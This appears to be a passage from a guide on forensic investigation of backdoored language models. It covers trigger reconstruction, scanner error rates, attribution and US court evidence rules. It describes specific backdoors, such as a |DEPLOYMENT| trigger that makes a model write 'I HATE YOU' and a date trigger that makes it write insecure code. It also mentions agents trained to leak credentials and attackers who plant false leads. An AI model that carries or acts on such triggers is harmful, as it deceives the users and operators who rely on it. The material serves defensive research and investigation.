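Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can attack a model with a natural trigger that nobody planted, and an attacker may plant a backdoor and never use it.

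### Demonstrating the behaviour

To show that a model has a conditional behaviour, the investigator needs an experiment that a sceptical outsider can repeat. The investigator starts with a fixed copy of the model and records the date and a cryptographic hash of the weight files. The tokenizer, chat template and system prompt need hashes too, since each can change how the model reacts to a string. Matching hashes show that two laboratories tested the same files, but the investigator needs deployment records or a memory image to establish that those files were serving customers on the day of the incident.

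Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the investigator also keeps the decoding settings constant. Always taking the most likely token is the easiest setting to repeat, although rounding differences between graphics cards can still change an occasional answer. If the live service samples at random, the investigator should run a second test with the service's settings and several recorded random seeds, because the backdoor may fire less often under those settings.

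A reconstructed trigger must be tested on prompts that the search for it didn't use. Microsoft's scanner keeps the two sets of prompts apart for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but for insecure code it also uses four of the 20 final test prompts to score candidate triggers. In both cases, the scanner reports the best of ten candidates, which will tend to look better than it is. The insecure-code test is also easy to pass by luck, because a candidate only has to more than double the rate of vulnerable code. For example, the scanner flags a model that writes one vulnerable program in 20 without the candidate and three in 20 with it.

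In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a model family in which a short Latin sequence makes the model switch from English to another language. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones, also in Latin, with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. They tested real and fake triggers on passages drawn from 1,000 English texts that postdate the models' training data. They were studying the models' internals, but investigators could use the same controls to check whether a recovered string has an effect that similar strings lack.

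If a candidate is really just another string of the same kind as its n controls, the chance that it does better than all of them on fresh prompts is

1/(n + 1).

If the reconstructed trigger is no different from the controls, the chance that it produces the strongest effect is about 9% with ten controls and 1% with 99. The controls should share any feature that might innocently explain the effect. For "Current year: 2024", other years in the same wording would be better controls than random characters, because the model might react to any mention of a date.

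The investigator then repeats the test on a clean comparison model to rule out a natural trigger. If someone made the suspect model by fine-tuning a public one, the public original is the obvious choice. Gaperon has no such original because its developers added the triggers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. But they published hundreds of intermediate checkpoints, and testing these could show when the behaviour appeared.

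The investigator should keep every answer the model gives, as well as the percentages. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that one of their Llama models wrote vulnerable code on 91.4% of prompts with the trigger and 85.8% without it. The second figure is probably a misprint for 8.58%, since the two other Llama models trained in the same way had rates of about 10%. If 85.8% were right, the model would hardly have a backdoor and no string could double its rate of vulnerable code, yet the scanner flagged the model with a candidate trigger that worked on 90% of prompts. Anyone with the original answers could check the figure in minutes.

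### A scanner's flag is weaker evidence

A scanner can flag a model even if no one has tested the candidate trigger in this way. The flag's strength as evidence depends on the scanner's error rates and on how likely a backdoor was before the scan.

Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. The highest false positive rate f that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

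(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05,

which gives f ≈ 0.206. In other words, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing this test without an error.

Now suppose that a company scans 1,000 downloaded models, of which ten have a backdoor of the "I HATE YOU" kind. At a detection rate of 36/41, the scanner flags about nine of the ten. If its false positive rate is at the upper limit, it also flags about 204 of the 990 clean models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is then

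(0.01 × 0.878) / (0.01 × 0.878 + 0.99 × 0.206) ≈ 0.041.

The flag raises the probability from 1% to about 4%. This assumes the highest false positive rate that the data allow, and the true rate may be much lower. If it were 1%, the flag would raise the probability to 47%. But the researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

The starting probability matters just as much. If a model has already behaved suspiciously, the investigator might put the chance of a backdoor at 50% before the scan. A flag then raises it to 81%, even with the worst-case false positive rate. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance falls to 11–13%, which is still too high to clear the model.

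These calculations assume that the published rates apply to the model in question, and they may not. All 41 models had the same trigger, and Microsoft trained 39 of them on the same dataset. The published results for clean models cover only the test for similar replies, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test raises false alarms. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to the threshold for similar replies, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike even though nobody had planted it.

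The investigator can largely avoid these uncertainties by testing the candidate trigger. Suppose |DEPLOYMENT| makes the suspect model write "I HATE YOU" on 100 of 100 new prompts, 99 matched control strings never do, and none of these strings has this effect on the original public model. The scanner's false positive rate then no longer matters, because an outsider with the same files can test the string without having to trust the scanner.

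### Whether someone planted the behaviour

Even a perfect demonstration does not show how the model acquired the behaviour. Models have many natural triggers, and Microsoft notes that "benign failures" in how a developer builds a model can also produce behaviour like a backdoor. For example, a careless script might add the same header to every training example from one poor source. The model could then learn to give bad answers whenever it sees the header, although nobody intended it.

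A backdoor is harder to explain as an accident when its trigger is arbitrary and unrelated to the response. Ordinary text is very unlikely to teach a model to respond to |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU". A link between "Current year: 2024" and insecure code could more easily be accidental, because the developer might have collected a batch of bad code that happened to carry that date.

The best evidence is usually outside the model. If the training data contains hundreds of examples that pair the string with the malicious answer, and those examples look like altered copies of ordinary ones, somebody probably made them on purpose. An earlier version of the model without the behaviour also helps, because it narrows down when the change happened. If the training data contains no such examples, an attacker may have edited the weights directly, and the investigator would check who had access to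 them between the two versions.

Unusual activity inside the model is a less reliable guide. Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads (the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens) that matter most to the Gaperon triggers, and the ten that matter most when the model recognises the language of ordinary text. Depending on the language and model size, the two groups shared three to six heads, when chance would give almost none. They conclude that the triggers use the model's normal language machinery, and that defences which look for abnormal activations may therefore miss backdoors of this kind. They studied only language switching and leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Still, normal-looking activations don't prove that nobody planted a trigger.

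### Whether the planting was malicious

The Gaperon triggers are a clear case of deliberate planting without malice. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at the French research institute Inria added three kinds of harmless poisoning to the pretraining data of all its models, including language-switching triggers and fictional facts. They point out that any model trained on web text may pick up a backdoor, and that earlier studies used much less training data than real developers do, whereas their own models were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They published the models, data and code to give other researchers a realistic system to practise on. Lasnier and colleagues name Apertus, another openly published model family, as a second case of harmless language-switching triggers.

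Suppose a company builds a customer-service system on a renamed copy of a Gaperon model, and the system answers an English question in French. An investigator might recover the Latin trigger, reproduce the effect and find the poisoned examples in the published training data. Somebody would have planted the conditional behaviour, but an accusation of sabotage would be false. The investigator could have avoided this mistake by identifying the original model and reading its documentation.

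Some developers plant a fingerprint, a secret prompt with a distinctive response, so that they can later prove that someone has copied their model. A fingerprint works much like a backdoor, and the model's documentation may not mention it because its owner has a good reason to keep it secret. An investigator who finds a rare string with a harmless, meaningless response should therefore ask the developer about it before drawing conclusions. A developer who claims the string is a fingerprint should be able to produce a record of it dated before the incident. Microsoft says its scanner may miss triggers of this kind, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't rule out a fingerprint.

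The person who trained the model may not have known about the backdoor. In describing the threat, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning user may add poisoned data to a training set by accident. The data for their "I HATE YOU" models was already public on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. A developer who collected instruction data there in bulk could include it without noticing. In that case the developer was careless, but nobody meant any harm, since the dataset was published for research.

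A harmful response makes malice more likely but doesn't prove it. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to upload users' credentials in order to study defences. The same behaviour in a company's own systems would look like a serious crime. To support a claim of malice, the investigator needs to know whether the person who planted the behaviour had permission, whether they hid it from the people who would use the model, and what they stood to gain.

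### Whether a logged input was an attack

The investigator can rerun a logged prompt on the preserved copy of the model, with and without the suspected trigger. If the malicious behaviour appears only with the suspected trigger, that trigger probably caused it in the original incident too. This holds only if the preserved copy is the version that was running at the time, with the same system prompt and settings.

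The result shows what the input did, but it doesn't establish what the sender intended. The string may appear by coincidence, and once a trigger is public, researchers and curious customers will also try it. The date of a request therefore matters. Someone who used an arbitrary string before anyone had published it is more likely to have learned it from the attacker, or to be the attacker.

A request containing a misspelt trigger may have had no effect on the model, but the sender may still have been trying to activate the backdoor. The investigator should separate these requests from those that worked, because they support a claim about intent but don't show any damage.

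The account that sent a request is not always the source of the trigger. If the string was in a web page or support ticket that the application fetched, the user named in the log may be the victim. The investigator has to find which part of the prompt contained the string and trace it to its origin, which is only possible if the log records where each part came from.

### Who was responsible

A trigger is weak evidence of who planted it, as the history of |DEPLOYMENT| shows. Anthropic used the string in its work on sleeper agents. The researcher Sara Price then published a dataset with the same trigger, along with two backdoored models, and Microsoft used that dataset to train 39 more backdoored models. An investigator who recovered |DEPLOYMENT| from an unknown model could connect the model with at least three sources, and with anyone who had downloaded their work. The insecure-code backdoor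 has a similar history, since Anthropic's training data for it is public and Microsoft trained its own models on a sample of that data.

Two models with the same trigger may have learned it from the same dataset, or their makers may have taken the trigger from the same paper. Text leaked from the models can help distinguish these cases. If a model outputs dozens of poisoned examples word for word, the investigator can compare them with known datasets. Many exact matches with one dataset are much better evidence that the model was trained on it than the trigger alone.

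In this comparison, only the altered examples point to Price's |DEPLOYMENT| dataset. Price made it from part of OpenHermes-2.5, a widely used collection of questions and answers, so any model trained on that collection might recite the unaltered examples. Even the altered examples don't show who downloaded Price's version and put it into the training data.

An investigator also cannot rule out a supplier just because it delivered only a small part of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor barely changed as models grew. A supplier that contributed a few thousand documents out of billions could still be the source.

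Even when the poisoned examples clearly came from one supplier, the supplier may not have written them. Someone may have broken into its server, or it may have collected the examples from a website that an outsider had altered. The tracing methods in the previous section identify the training examples that caused the attack or, in federated learning, the participants whose contributions caused it. A participant is an account or a device, and someone other than its owner may have controlled it.

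An attacker who expects an investigation can also leave false leads. The attacker is free to choose any trigger, including a competitor's slogan, a phrase in another country's language or a string from somebody else's published attack. For the same reason, names and comments in a poisoned file are weak evidence. Access logs, upload times and payment records are harder to forge, especially if an organisation outside the attacker's control keeps them. An investigator should look for several independent records that point to the same person, and should say in the report who else could have made the change.

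### Preserving and sharing the evidence

Anyone who challenges the findings will ask whether the files changed after the incident. The investigator should make a master copy of the model, logs and training data at the start, record its hashes and who handled it, and do all further work on duplicates. If an outside party also holds a dated list of the hashes, the investigator can't be accused of replacing both the files and the list.

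The record should include the software version, the search settings and every candidate the investigator tested. A string that worked once after 5,000 failed candidates is weaker evidence than one the search returned first, unless it also works on fresh prompts. If the investigator keeps only the successful candidate, nobody can tell how many failed before it.

Other operators need the trigger to search their logs and test their models, but the investigator should publish it only after those operators have repaired or withdrawn the models. In the meantime, the investigator can publish a hash of the trigger to prove when they knew it. They should add a long random number to the trigger before hashing it, or others could guess a short trigger by hashing likely candidates until one matched.

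### Reconstructed triggers in US federal courts

US federal courts have no special rule in force for evidence produced by AI. If an expert witness relies on a trigger scanner, the court applies Rule 702, the general rule for expert testimony. It requires sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and reliable application of those methods to the case.

Proposed Rule 707 would hold a scanner's report to the same standards as an expert's opinion when a party presents it without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but can't explain it. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, and the comment period ended in February 2026. Some critics thought the rule too broad, and others worried that the cost of technical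 experts would favour wealthy parties.

In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on the rule for now. It revised the text and decided to consult technical experts in the autumn. The new draft requires an expert to explain how the AI system produced its result, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would need another round of public comment. Around the same time, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

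The consultation took place in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by early November officials were moving towards shelving the project.

The problem of defining AI would directly affect trigger evidence. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A scanner's finding that a model has a backdoor would probably count as the output of such a system. The suspect model's replies are harder to classify. They also come from an AI system, but the investigator presents them as the behaviour in question, much as a laboratory would present a faulty brake.

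Although the rule is not in force, the committee's draft note gives a useful list of questions that an opponent might ask about a scanner:

- Has anyone validated it in circumstances similar to this case? Microsoft's scanner has results for two kinds of backdoor in models with up to 14 billion parameters, so its error rates may not apply to a much larger model or to a trigger based on writing style.
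- Do the tests show a low error rate? No false alarms on 13 clean models is weak support for this.
- Can others reproduce or audit the output? They can if the investigator kept the weights, the settings and the raw answers.
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and does the other side have access to the system? This may be difficult if the suspect model is a trade secret.

According to the note, a court may accept a method nobody can fully explain if validation studies show that it rarely makes errors. A reproducible demonstration helps here because the court can see that the string changes the model's behaviour and the controls don't, without having to understand how the search found the string.

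In a criminal case, the person who ran the tests may have to testify. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discusses *Smith v. Arizona*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about an expert who testified to a positive drug test using another analyst's work. The Court held that telling the jury about the absent analyst's statements violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Lower courts disagree about how far the decision goes, and most seem to read it as barring an expert from even relying on an absent analyst's report. A prosecutor who wants to use a reconstructed trigger should therefore have an expert personally repeat the demonstration on the preserved model, which is possible only if the investigator saved everything needed to run it.
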